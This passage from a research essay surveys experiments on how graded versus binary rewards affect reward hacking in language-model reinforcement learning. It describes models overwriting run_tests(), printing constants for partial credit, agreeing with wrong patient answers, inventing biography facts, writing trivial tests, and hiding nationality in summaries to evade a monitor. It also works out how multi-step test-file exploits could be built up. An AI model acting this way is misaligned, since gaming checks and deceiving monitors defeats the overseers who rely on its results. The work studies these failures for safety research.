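The higher reward for EQU mattered too. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function, and 20 would have reduced fitness if EQU had earned nothing. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) later ran Avida with rewards that did not rise with difficulty. Any function earned an organism the resources to reproduce, and EQU evolved in none of 50 populations. This fits the condition that the fuller version of a behaviour must score higher than the partial one.

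Zaman and colleagues also produced EQU without rising rewards. They added parasites that could infect a host only if both performed the same function, and that took 80% of an infected host's processing time. Hosts gained by switching to functions that few parasites performed, which were usually harder. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations. Pressures other than graded rewards can therefore build a complex behaviour in stages. A developer who keeps patching the simplest exploits during training might create a similar pressure towards complicated ones, though this is only an analogy.

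Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from useful simpler ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. The complaint does apply to reward hacking, however, because intermediate rewards match the parts of an exploit only by accident.

### Programs that the starting model never wrote

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer parallel to language-model training. It introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all before. The main experiment uses puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen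 solutions during its earlier training.

In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training it, all with 48 puzzles per update and 16 rollouts per puzzle:

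| Reward | Result on HAS puzzles |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Early gains in pass rate that level off after about 100 updates; fewer than 0.01% of programs pass every test |
| Pass rate first, then binary | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The binary reward failed because every group was an all-fail group, as the theory predicts. The pass-rate reward did not teach the task either, but it moved the model to a point where complete solutions were merely rare, and the model could then learn the task from the binary reward. If one program in 10,000 is fully correct, then at 768 rollouts per update, a correct program appears about once every 13 updates. This gives the model very little to learn from, which may explain why the plateau lasted so long.

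One possible reason the pass-rate reward stalled is that factories can earn partial credit easily. A factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer. A factory written by the starting model shows a milder version of this problem. Asked to find blue, red, red, red, the model wrote a factory that stopped scanning if the tape's first colour was not blue. The trained model's factory instead returned to an earlier state and kept scanning. The starting model's design contains most of the right idea, and repairing it makes more tests pass, so in this case earning more partial credit reflects real progress.

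The method did not work on PREPEND, a harder task family in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. Pass-rate training raised the pass rate a little and then stalled. No program ever passed all the tests, so a binary reward would have provided no learning signal after this warm-up.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles. They first trained the model on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. REGEX puzzles involve checking whether a tape matches a pattern, while in COMPR puzzles the factory must read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. Training on REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, but training on COMPR did not. REGEX and HAS both involve detecting patterns, so what the model learned on REGEX carried over to HAS.

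Likewise, cheating habits learned on easier tasks may carry over only to cheats that involve similar steps, and similar difficulty alone may not be enough.

### Competition problems with pass-rate and binary rewards

Li and colleagues tested whether pass-rate rewards help on a broad mixture of ordinary programming problems. They used 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench for training and 403 newer ones for testing. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and also trained the DeepSeek model with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Within each comparison, they changed only the reward.

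The table gives the average chance, in percent, that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes every test, a measure known as pass@*k*.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
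| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With a single attempt, the two rewards give nearly equal scores except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward's score is 2.2 points higher. With 16 attempts, the binary reward gives higher scores in all four comparisons, by about two points. The pass-rate reward sped up early training for the first model under GRPO, but the binary reward caught up.

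The model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under the two rewards. In the main comparison (the first row), Li and colleagues counted a training problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. The outcomes agreed on 97% of training problems, with 2,650 solved under both rewards and 774 under neither. The remaining 97 were split almost evenly between the two rewards. On the test problems, agreement was 94%, with 15 solved only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training. If partial credit let the model learn tasks that it could not learn from a binary reward, it should have solved some of the 774 training problems after pass-rate training, but they stayed unsolved under both rewards.

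Li and colleagues tried two more elaborate rewards on the main model. The *reweighted* pass-rate reward gave harder tests more weight. They estimated each test's difficulty from the pass rates of three models and sorted the tests into easy, medium and hard. This reward gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than the plain pass rate. The *two-stage* reward resembled Sun and colleagues' recipe, with pass rates for the first 256 updates and a binary reward for the other 512. It gave a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.8%, almost exactly the same as a binary reward throughout.

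Other coding experiments have found better results with graded rewards. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) compares graded and binary rewards on machine-written tests, and the graded reward does better on all four reported scores, by 0.03 to 0.83 points. Without the step that checks the tests for errors, its lead grew to between 1.2 and 2.4 points, probably because one wrong test denies a correct program its binary reward but lowers its pass rate only slightly. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which presents the VeRPO reward scheme, reports gains of up to 8.83 points in pass@1 from combining adjusted partial credit with a reward for full success. The results of Li and colleagues therefore show that rewarding the simple fraction of tests passed, as many projects do, can give a model plenty of feedback without improving its final performance,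 but they do not rule out useful partial credit in programming.

### More feedback, but in what direction?

Intermediate rewards easily give more groups a learning signal. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a voice agent that handles customer requests by calling software tools over many turns. When they rewarded only full success, all rollouts received the same reward in 84% of groups, so those groups produced no update. Adding 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one cut that share to 0.4%.

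Training raised the agent's success rate on a separate benchmark from 24% to 53%. The agent also used slightly fewer turns than before, so it had not learned to collect rewards through needless tool calls. But the benchmark results include no agent trained on outcomes alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the intermediate rewards.

Li and colleagues first ruled out the possibility that their pass-rate reward had failed because it was nearly binary in practice. Among groups whose rollouts did not all receive the same score, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the rollouts in those groups had intermediate scores. They then examined the direction in which the updates moved the model.

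For this they took an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from pass-rate training and selected 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs was fully correct. They obtained a correct program for each problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed programs and measured whether the correct program, which was not used in training, became more probable.

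On average, the probability of the correct program hardly changed. When the researchers added a rewritten version of that program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the probability rose clearly under both the pass-rate and the binary reward. When they repeated the measurement for individual failed programs, they found that within many groups some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

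To find out why, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small repair could fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong core method, was far too slow, or relied on rules of thumb or special cases that happened to pass many tests. The program that multiplied a whole grid into one enormous number and passed 84% of its tests is a harmful example.

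Both helpful (repairable) and harmful (dead-end) programs appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best repairable program. On the rest, the best repairable program did at least as well, so the pass rate is a poor guide but doesn't usually favor dead ends. However, GRPO compares every program with the group average, so it can reinforce a dead end and discourage a repairable program even when the best program is repairable. Such conflicts affected 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%).

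The second figure is less firm than the first. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions for the judge and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of hard problems on which a dead end outscored every repairable program stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, but the share with conflicting updates ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%. Conflicts are common under every version, but how common depends on how strictly the judge defines a dead end.

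The probe measures only movement towards one particular correct program after one update, so it could miss a group that moved the model towards a different correct solution, or towards a state from which later updates could find one. In the EQU experiment, for example, the lines that reached EQU took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, some of them backwards. A line heading for one finished program might have shown no progress if measured by its distance from another. But the final scores agree with the probe, so it is unlikely that the pass-rate reward was producing large hidden gains.

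### Payments on and off the path

The results of Sun and colleagues and those of Li and colleagues conflict less than they first seem to. In both studies, rewarding pass rates sped up early training but did not by itself lead to more complete solutions. The studies differ in whether the faster start helped later, probably because of two features of the tasks.

The two experiments differ in their starting points. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of the training problems, so a binary reward had successes to reinforce from the beginning, and skills learned on easier problems could carry over to harder ones. On the HAS puzzles, there were initially no successes. The experiments also differ in how much their problems have in common. Every HAS puzzle needs the same scanning technique, so a partial improvement on one puzzle is useful on all of them. Competition problems need many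 different algorithms, and a high-scoring wrong method often has to be thrown away.

The general explanation is that intermediate rewards help when they are given for steps toward the goal. Neither team varied this directly, so the explanation could have been fitted to the results afterwards. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) test it more directly in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They trained one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on generated arithmetic problems whose solutions need chains of different lengths, and varied what the model received intermediate rewards for.

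One version rewarded every step that a judge found logically consistent, even if the step didn't help solve the problem. Another rewarded intermediate results from a reference solution, because the final answer depends on those results or an equivalent route. Any attempt that reached the right answer got full credit, so a partial solution could never outscore a complete one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after equal amounts of training.

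| What the reward paid for | Chain length 8 | Chain length 16 | Chain length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logically consistent steps | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Required results, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Required results, credited to the part that reached them | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On short chains, the binary reward works well, and rewarding consistent steps cuts its success rate by more than half. At length 16, the binary reward barely improves on the untrained model, while rewarding required intermediate results multiplies the success rate by four or five. At length 24, rewarding these results helps only if the algorithm credits the part of the attempt that reached them. A single score for a long attempt also reinforces everything else the model did, so the model can fail to learn even when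 it is rewarded for steps the task requires.

Fu and colleagues also trained a larger model on hard mathematics problems, each of which it had failed in 16 attempts. In one run, the limit on answer length was so tight that the model never finished a problem, and all of its reward came from intermediate results. When it was later allowed longer answers, this model solved more problems than one trained with a looser limit, which had learned to guess early. Intermediate rewards alone can therefore teach a model parts of a behaviour that it first completes after training ends. An agent might similarly learn the first steps of an exploit in short training tasks and have room to finish it only in longer ones.

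Intermediate rewards that depend on reaching the goal cannot start the learning process if the model never reaches it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a route through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, a task it never solved at the start. They tried VinePPO, which values each step by how much it raises the chance of success, estimated by completing the attempt several times from that point. Every completion failed, so every step had a value of zero. Although VinePPO can give graded rewards, here it scored every attempt the same, as a binary reward would have.

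They then used stronger models to complete the attempts, which solved the task 65% and 85% of the time. About half of the steps now received a non-zero value, but the model still never learned the task and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the stronger models were too different from the one in training. Rewarding a model for reaching a position does little to help it learn the task if only a stronger model can finish from there.

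A binary reward did work when easier examples were mixed in. Training on networks with five branches of five points led the model to solve the large ones. Training on networks with only two branches, or with branches only two points long, did not, because the model learned shortcuts such as checking two branches and stopping. As with the REGEX puzzles, the easier task had to require the same behaviour as the harder one.

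### Do the pieces of an exploit lie on the path?

None of these experiments compared the parts of an exploit with those of a correct program, so what follows is inference. The answer seems to depend on how the exploit gets its score.

Suppose a task's tests are split equally among five unprotected files, and an agent can overwrite the expected answers in each. Each file it edits adds 0.2 to the pass rate, whatever else it has done, and no later edit requires it to undo an earlier one. This path to a full pass rate is smoother than the path to most correct programs, where a method that passes 84% of the tests may be useless for the rest. The agent can also edit the files in any order, so there are many such paths.

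The search is shorter when the model can make the edits in any order. If it edits any given file in 2% of rollouts, about 10% of rollouts contain at least one of the five edits, so the first rewarded edit appears after about 10 rollouts. Assuming, as before, that training makes each edit reliable once it has appeared, the model needs about 116 rollouts to find all five, compared with 250 if the edits only worked in a fixed order. Under a binary reward, the first rollout with all five edits would take more than 300 million rollouts to appear, on average.

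Exploits of this kind may also avoid the conflicts that Li and colleagues found. A repair to one program usually doesn't help with the next problem, but editing a test file works the same way on every problem with unprotected tests. An edit that appears in 2% of rollouts occurs about 20 times in a batch of 1,024, and wherever it earns more reward than the honest attempts in its group, the updates all push in the same direction. In this respect, such exploits are more like the HAS puzzles than a mixture of competition problems.

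Intermediate rewards should help exploits that begin with unrewarded setup steps less than they help correct programs, which are more likely to pass through states the designer chose to reward. Rewards tied to a reference solution, like those of Fu and colleagues, would be especially unhelpful to such exploits, because an honest solution does not need to unlock a file.

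## Experiments with a known loophole: graded against binary rewards

Researchers disagree about how graded rewards affect a model that has a way to cheat. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, argues that they invite hacking because each added component is one more thing to exploit, while a sparse reward, given only for the final outcome, leaves less to manipulate. DeepCoder fits this view, since VentureBeat credited its binary reward with preventing shortcuts. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite in their survey of reward hacking. They note that a reward based only on the final answer gives a sound argument and an invented one the same score if both reach the correct answer, and they expect supervision of individual steps to narrow such loopholes.

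The disagreement is partly about what "denser" means. A designer can make rewards denser by adding new checks, for example on the model's reasoning, or by scoring the same tests more finely. Only new checks can reveal a cheat that the old ones missed. If a model replaces the test function with one that approves everything, it gets the full reward under either a pass rate or a binary score. So even if Wang and colleagues are right about checking individual steps, pass rates may not help.

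### Pass rates when the model can overwrite the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each run had 400 updates, with 16 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. They ran each condition with ten random seeds.

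The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's own code defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one. The model could then get full marks for a wrong program by writing a test function that returned immediately, printed values without checking them, or checked only the examples in the problem statement. Neither the prompt nor any earlier training by the researchers encouraged the model to do this.

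Wong and colleagues counted a response as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. They considered hacking to have broken out in a run once hacks outnumbered correct responses.

The standard reward was 3.0 for passing every test and nothing for passing only some. The graded version was 3.0 times the fraction of tests passed. Both versions added 0.5 if the code compiled, so the standard "sparse" reward had three levels instead of two. The extra 0.5 probably had little effect on hacking, because honest solutions and hacks both have to compile.

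With the pass-rate reward, hacking broke out slightly later on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra time came between the first hack and the outbreak; the model didn't take longer to discover its first hack. The first 50 hacks in each run also had a lower average advantage, probably because partial credit raised the mean reward of the rollouts they were compared with, as in the earlier calculation of a diluted advantage. By the end of training, hacking rates and coding performance differed only slightly between the two rewards.

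The pass-rate reward therefore didn't prevent hacking, and there is no sign that it encouraged it. However, the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase. All ten runs with the standard reward and no monitoring ended in hacking, so the pass-rate reward could not have led to hacking in more runs, only to hacking that started earlier. With ten seeds per condition, small differences in timing are also hard to tell from chance.

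A more basic limitation is that the exploit fits into a single response and usually earns the full test reward at once. No half-finished exploit exists to earn partial credit, so nearly all the extra credit goes to honest attempts. The result supports the prediction that partial credit for honest work weakens a finished exploit at first, but the experiment does not test whether partial credit helps a model assemble an exploit from several steps.

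The exploit was also easy to find. In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in about 0.09% of its responses. At that rate, the first attempt would appear after about four updates, and a full run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about 92 attempts even if training never made them more common. Some of those attempts would fail, but there would soon be complete hacks for a binary reward to reinforce.

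### A piece of an exploit that spreads without partial credit

Wong and colleagues also tried to stop hacking by using the real tests to identify every hack and excluding those rollouts from both the group statistics and the policy update. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

This happened because the screening left in responses that contained a correct solution and also overwrote the tests. These responses passed the real tests, so they did not count as hacks and still earned the full reward. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so it reinforced the new test function along with the correct solution. The model then also overwrote the tests on problems it couldn't solve, where the same function turned a failure into a hack.

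Screening can even favor overwriting the tests. Suppose the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, whether or not it overwrites the tests. In a group of 16, four rollouts overwrite the tests, and one of them is correct. The other twelve leave the tests alone, and three of those are correct. Screening removes the three rollouts in which a wrong program passed the new tests. Of the remaining 13, four are correct, including the one that overwrote the tests, and get an advantage of +1.5 each. The other nine, which all left the tests alone, are wrong and get −0.67 each.

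The only remaining rollout that overwrites the tests has an advantage of +1.5, and the advantages of the twelve ordinary rollouts add up to −1.5. Overwriting is now associated with success because screening removed the cases in which it accompanied a wrong program, even though it had no effect on whether the model solved the problem. Overwrites that fail their own tests counteract this association, since they stay in the group with a low score. Wong and colleagues explain the outbreaks more simply, saying that without a penalty the model never learns that the hack is bad behaviour. When they used screening in other tasks, they paired it with a monitor that flags more responses, to remove many of the attempted hacks too.

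This result contradicts the claim that a binary reward can't reinforce any part of an exploit until a rollout contains all of it. Overwriting the tests doesn't help a model that has already solved the problem, but it becomes more common because it appears in successful rollouts. An agent could learn a setup step the same way, as in the earlier case of unlocking files during honest work. This can happen without partial credit, as long as the model can take the step without breaking an honest solution.

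If the step makes the attempt fail, a binary reward can discourage it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a very similar loophole and also gave 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. They trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From the first updates, both models often rewrote the test function, but they filled it with real checks that their own programs failed. By about the tenth update, they had mostly stopped doing this and were trying to solve the problems. At about update 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and successful hacks soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

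The exploit had two parts, replacing the test function and leaving out the real checks. The reward for passing tests gave nothing for the first part alone and seems to have made it rarer, but this effect lasted only about 15 updates. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned from the honest attempts in between what kind of output passes, which then helped them hack. Alternatively, the second part may have been simple enough for the models to find by chance. If it had been much rarer, the decline in the first part might have lasted far longer.

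### Why easier problems help more than partial credit

The model's rate of honest success had a clearer effect on hacking than the choice between pass-rate and binary rewards. In Wong and colleagues' main experiments, the model started with a 20% success rate on its training problems, and hacking emerged in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, where the model started at 49%, hacking emerged in 60% of unmonitored runs, and about 70 updates later on average. Extending training on the easier set from 400 to 800 updates barely changed hacking rates, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking in some runs rather than just delaying it.

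Wu and Tang also found that on easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is good evidence that a shortage of reward from correct solutions causes the return to hacking, because the cap changed how much correct solutions counted without changing the problems.

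Partial credit and easier problems both raise the scores of honest attempts, but only easier problems clearly reduced hacking. One likely reason is that a complete solution earns as much as a hack, while a partial solution always earns less. If eight rollouts in a group of 16 solve the problem honestly, one hacks and seven fail, then under a binary reward all nine successes have the same advantage, 0.88. The update therefore reinforces honest solutions eight times as often as the hack. If the honest rollouts pass only most of the tests, for partial credit, the hack still has the highest score in the group, even if its lead is smaller.

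Under this explanation, partial credit should have a lasting effect on hacking only if it helps the model reach complete solutions. Li and colleagues found that it did not help in this way in their experiments on ordinary programming problems.

### An exploit that grows by degrees

Wong and colleagues also built a task in which an exploit can grow gradually. The model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person, and judge models extract the factual claims and compare them with the person's Wikipedia page. The reward adds scores for correctness (the fraction of claims that the page supports), detail (the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1) and writing quality, and subtracts a penalty for overly simple language. To create a loophole, the researchers doubled the weight of the detail score.

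With the doubled weight, the models learned to invent facts. After 200 updates, their average detail score was 0.96 (more than 14 claims), while their correctness score was 0.11. Models trained with equal weights reached 0.37 for detail and 0.49 for correctness.

Both versions of the reward are graded, but they treat the first invented fact differently. Take a biography with five claims, of which two are true, and add false claims to it. Leaving out quality and language, the reward is:

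| Claims in the biography | Equal weights | Detail weight doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5, of which 2 are true | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| 6, of which 2 are true | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 15, of which 2 are true | 1.13 | 2.13 |

The finished exploit scores higher than the original biography in both columns. With equal weights, however, the first step toward it leaves the reward unchanged, because the sixth claim adds as much for detail as it takes away for correctness. With the doubled weight, each claim from the sixth to the fifteenth raises the reward.

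The experimental results are consistent with this. The biographies full of invented details would have scored 1.46 on average with equal weights. The component scores of the models trained with equal weights add up to only about 1.40, before any penalty for simple language. These models therefore also had access to an exploit worth at least as much as honest writing, but they did not find it in 200 training updates.

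This is the best evidence in these experiments that an exploit needs rewarded intermediate steps as well as a high final reward. It isn't conclusive, because doubling the weight also greatly increased the reward for the finished exploit, and a model can add many claims at once. The exploit also isn't multi-step in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because the model writes the paragraph in one go and each invented claim can earn reward without the others.

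### When partial credit leads nowhere

Partial credit can also teach a model a cheat that never develops further. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a language with relatively little public code. Normally they gave a reward of 1 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. In two extra runs, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of programs that were fully correct after training.

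| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With partial credit, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The difference on the LiveCodeBench problems could be ordinary variation between runs, since two other runs with the same group size and temperature but no partial credit scored 19.87 and 21.58. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger, at 9 to 11 points, but that comparison uses only one binary run.

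The models' behavior during training also suggests that the effect is real. The average partial credit rose clearly faster than the average reward for complete solutions. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, the models often announced a "draft" answer and then ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed string like "0".

With this reward, a program that doesn't attempt the problem can score higher on average than an honest attempt. Suppose honest programs are correct 10% of the time, run but give a wrong answer 40% of the time, and crash the other 50%. Their average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. A program that only prints "0" never crashes, so it gets 0.2 every time. Once every rollout in a group only prints "0", learning on that problem stops, because the group contains no honest solution or better cheat for the model to learn from.

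Printing a constant reliably earned partial credit, but it wasn't a stepping stone, because it doesn't bring the model closer to writing a correct program or tampering with the tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and the models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. Hard-coding isn't a stepping stone either, because it doesn't reveal the answers to the hidden tests.

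A third task from Wong and colleagues gives partial credit directly for a bad answer. A patient asks a medical question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. The model gets 1 if it agrees with a doctor's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Always agreeing with the patient therefore earns 0.75 on average. An honest model would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well, and the starting model did far worse than that on the training questions. During training, the model learned to endorse wrong suggestions, even though a correct answer always earned more than a wrong one.

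Intermediate rewards can also keep an agent busy for many steps without leading to a larger exploit. In a small student experiment on code repair, a network of about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests and ending the attempt. A separate, frozen language model made the edits. The sparse reward was 1 if the agent ended the attempt with all the available tests passing. The shaped reward added small amounts for intermediate steps, including 0.02 for the first test run after each edit and 0.10 for a new test that caught the bug.

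With the shaped reward, four of the five runs at first repaired more than 80% of the programs in a small evaluation sample. By the end of training, all five solved none of the held-out problems. The agents spent 31% of their actions on running tests and only 4% on ending the attempt, which was required to earn the final reward. Ten new tests that caught the bug would earn as much as a successful repair, and repairing the bug would stop the agent from earning more this way. The intermediate rewards therefore drew the agents away from the task, much as they did with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

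In the same experiment, training with the sparse reward hardly changed the agent's choices, which stayed close to random. The agent still repaired about 74% of the held-out programs, but only because the language model was good at the task, solving 79% on its own in a single attempt. The experiment used just 4,000 steps per run and 29 held-out problems, so it illustrates how one badly balanced reward can fail but provides little evidence about shaped rewards in general.

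Graded rewards can also disrupt training without teaching the model to cheat. In two of Wong and colleagues' pass-rate runs, responses suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit, and correctness collapsed. One of these runs had no loophole. Runs with the standard reward collapsed this way only when a monitor was also penalizing the model.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse came from comparing each response only with others on the same problem. On a very hard problem, a long and useless response scores about as badly as the rest, so its advantage is only slightly negative. On an easier problem, a partly correct program can have a strongly negative advantage because most other responses pass more tests. Over many updates, the useless responses become more common. A known bias in GRPO, which weakens the penalty on long responses, may have contributed. Two runs are too few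 to show how common this collapse is. Since the overlong responses earned little reward, it is a training failure rather than reward hacking.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on a multi-step exploit under both graded and binary rewards. The earlier example of ten tests split between two unprotected files would be a suitable task. The agent would act through tool calls, so overwriting each file would be a separate step. Held-out tests would measure how well it actually solved the task.

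An experiment on this task would need a third reward to separate two effects of replacing a binary reward with a pass rate. The pass rate gives credit for the first overwritten file, and it also gives credit for honest partial solutions, which compete with the exploit. The third reward could work like the pass rate, except that when the agent has overwritten only one file, the tests in that file are still scored against the original answers. Honest progress and the complete exploit would then earn the same as under the ordinary pass rate, but overwriting the first file would earn nothing. If the exploit developed sooner under the ordinary pass rate than under the third reward, the credit for the first overwritten file would be the likely cause.

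The complete exploit would also have to be rare at the start. Suppose the model overwrites each of the two files in 0.2% of rollouts, independently of the other. With 256 rollouts per update, as in the runs of Wong and colleagues, about one rollout per update would contain an edit to one of the files. Both edits would appear together about once in 250,000 rollouts. Without any reinforcement along the way, about two-thirds of runs as long as theirs would never contain the full exploit. The two edits may not be independent, so the researchers would have to measure the joint rate directly. They would also have to choose problems on which honest attempts score poorly, so that the first edit can outscore them.

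*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) contains multi-step tasks that require software tools, and compares closely related models to study how reinforcement learning affects hacking. Such tasks could provide more realistic environments for the experiment, but researchers would have to train models on them with each type of reward and check that no single action earns full marks.

The most informative measurement would be how often each edit appears before any rollout contains both. If partial credit builds the exploit piece by piece, single edits should become common under the ordinary pass rate, followed by the complete exploit. Under the other two rewards, single edits should stay rare. If they became common there too, something other than partial credit would be spreading them, such as the association with successful rollouts that defeated screening. If single edits became common under the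 pass rate but the second edit never followed, the agent would have reached a dead end like the Lua programs that print "0".

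## Observed training runs and agent trials: how multi-step exploits develop

The three environments of Farquhar and colleagues show most directly how multi-step exploits develop during training. In one of them, a simple exploit grew into a coordinated one. Trials of finished agents also show how long an exploit can get within a single attempt. Together, these studies show the order in which parts of an exploit appeared and what each part earned. None of them compares graded and binary rewards for the same exploit, so they can't show how much partial credit contributes.

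| Environment | Payment along the way | Payment for the result | Setup step of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | 0 to 1 for valid, correct tests, at one-tenth weight | Fraction of the agent's own tests that its program passes, minus a length penalty | Writing tests that are too easy |
| Loan applications | Penalty of up to 1 for mentioning nationality | +1 or −1 for the decision | Hiding nationality in a summary |
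| Camera Dropbox | −0.01 per move | 1 for each box in the hole | Blocking the camera |

### Tests that become easier

In test-driven development, the agent (Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model) reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program. A separate, fixed model scores each test 1 if the input is valid and the expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on how much of the problem the tests cover. The reward for the program is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues measured real success with held-out tests.

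The multi-step exploit is to write correct but very easy tests, then a program that can pass only those tests. To give the model room to improve, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. At first it wrote correct but rather narrow tests, and its programs had obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs were better, but the agent's tests were suspiciously narrow. For a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty text. An agent trained with the researchers' alternative method also tested sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 steps, the first agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.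 Later it settled on repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant.

Partial credit could explain the first of these changes. Suppose a program handles single words but not sentences, and three of the ten tests contain sentences. The program passes seven tests, and each sentence that the agent replaces with a single word adds 0.1 to its reward. A binary reward would stay at zero until the agent had replaced all three, as in the earlier calculation. The separate reward for test quality has far less effect. One test with a wrong expected answer lowers that reward by only 0.007, but it lowers a correct program's pass rate by 0.1.

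Once the agent repeated one test ten times, the pass rate could only be 0 or 1, because identical tests pass or fail together. The length penalty was then the main part of the reward that could still vary gradually. Farquhar and colleagues describe this penalty as small, but by their figures it typically reduced the reward by 0.2 to 1.0. Cutting a program from 300 characters to 100 raised the reward as much as passing four more tests. The researchers suspect that the penalty strengthened the exploit, since returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

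Across ten random seeds, ordinary training reached high measured scores, but the programs did badly on the held-out tests. The evidence for the sequence of steps is weaker because it comes from reading transcripts from different points in training. The researchers also didn't try removing the reward for narrower tests, so the agent might have reached the repeated test without that reward.

### From a slanted summary to a private code

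In the loan environment, the agent summarizes a synthetic loan application and then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matches the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. They want the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalizes summaries that mention or hint at it.

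The decision itself earns a binary reward of +1 if it matches the data and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that relies on cash flow alone averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that knows the nationality can average 1.

Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. They hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary was favorable when the applicant was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary emphasized how little money was left. Switching the nationality across many applications greatly reduced the agents' reward, which confirms that nationality was driving the decisions.

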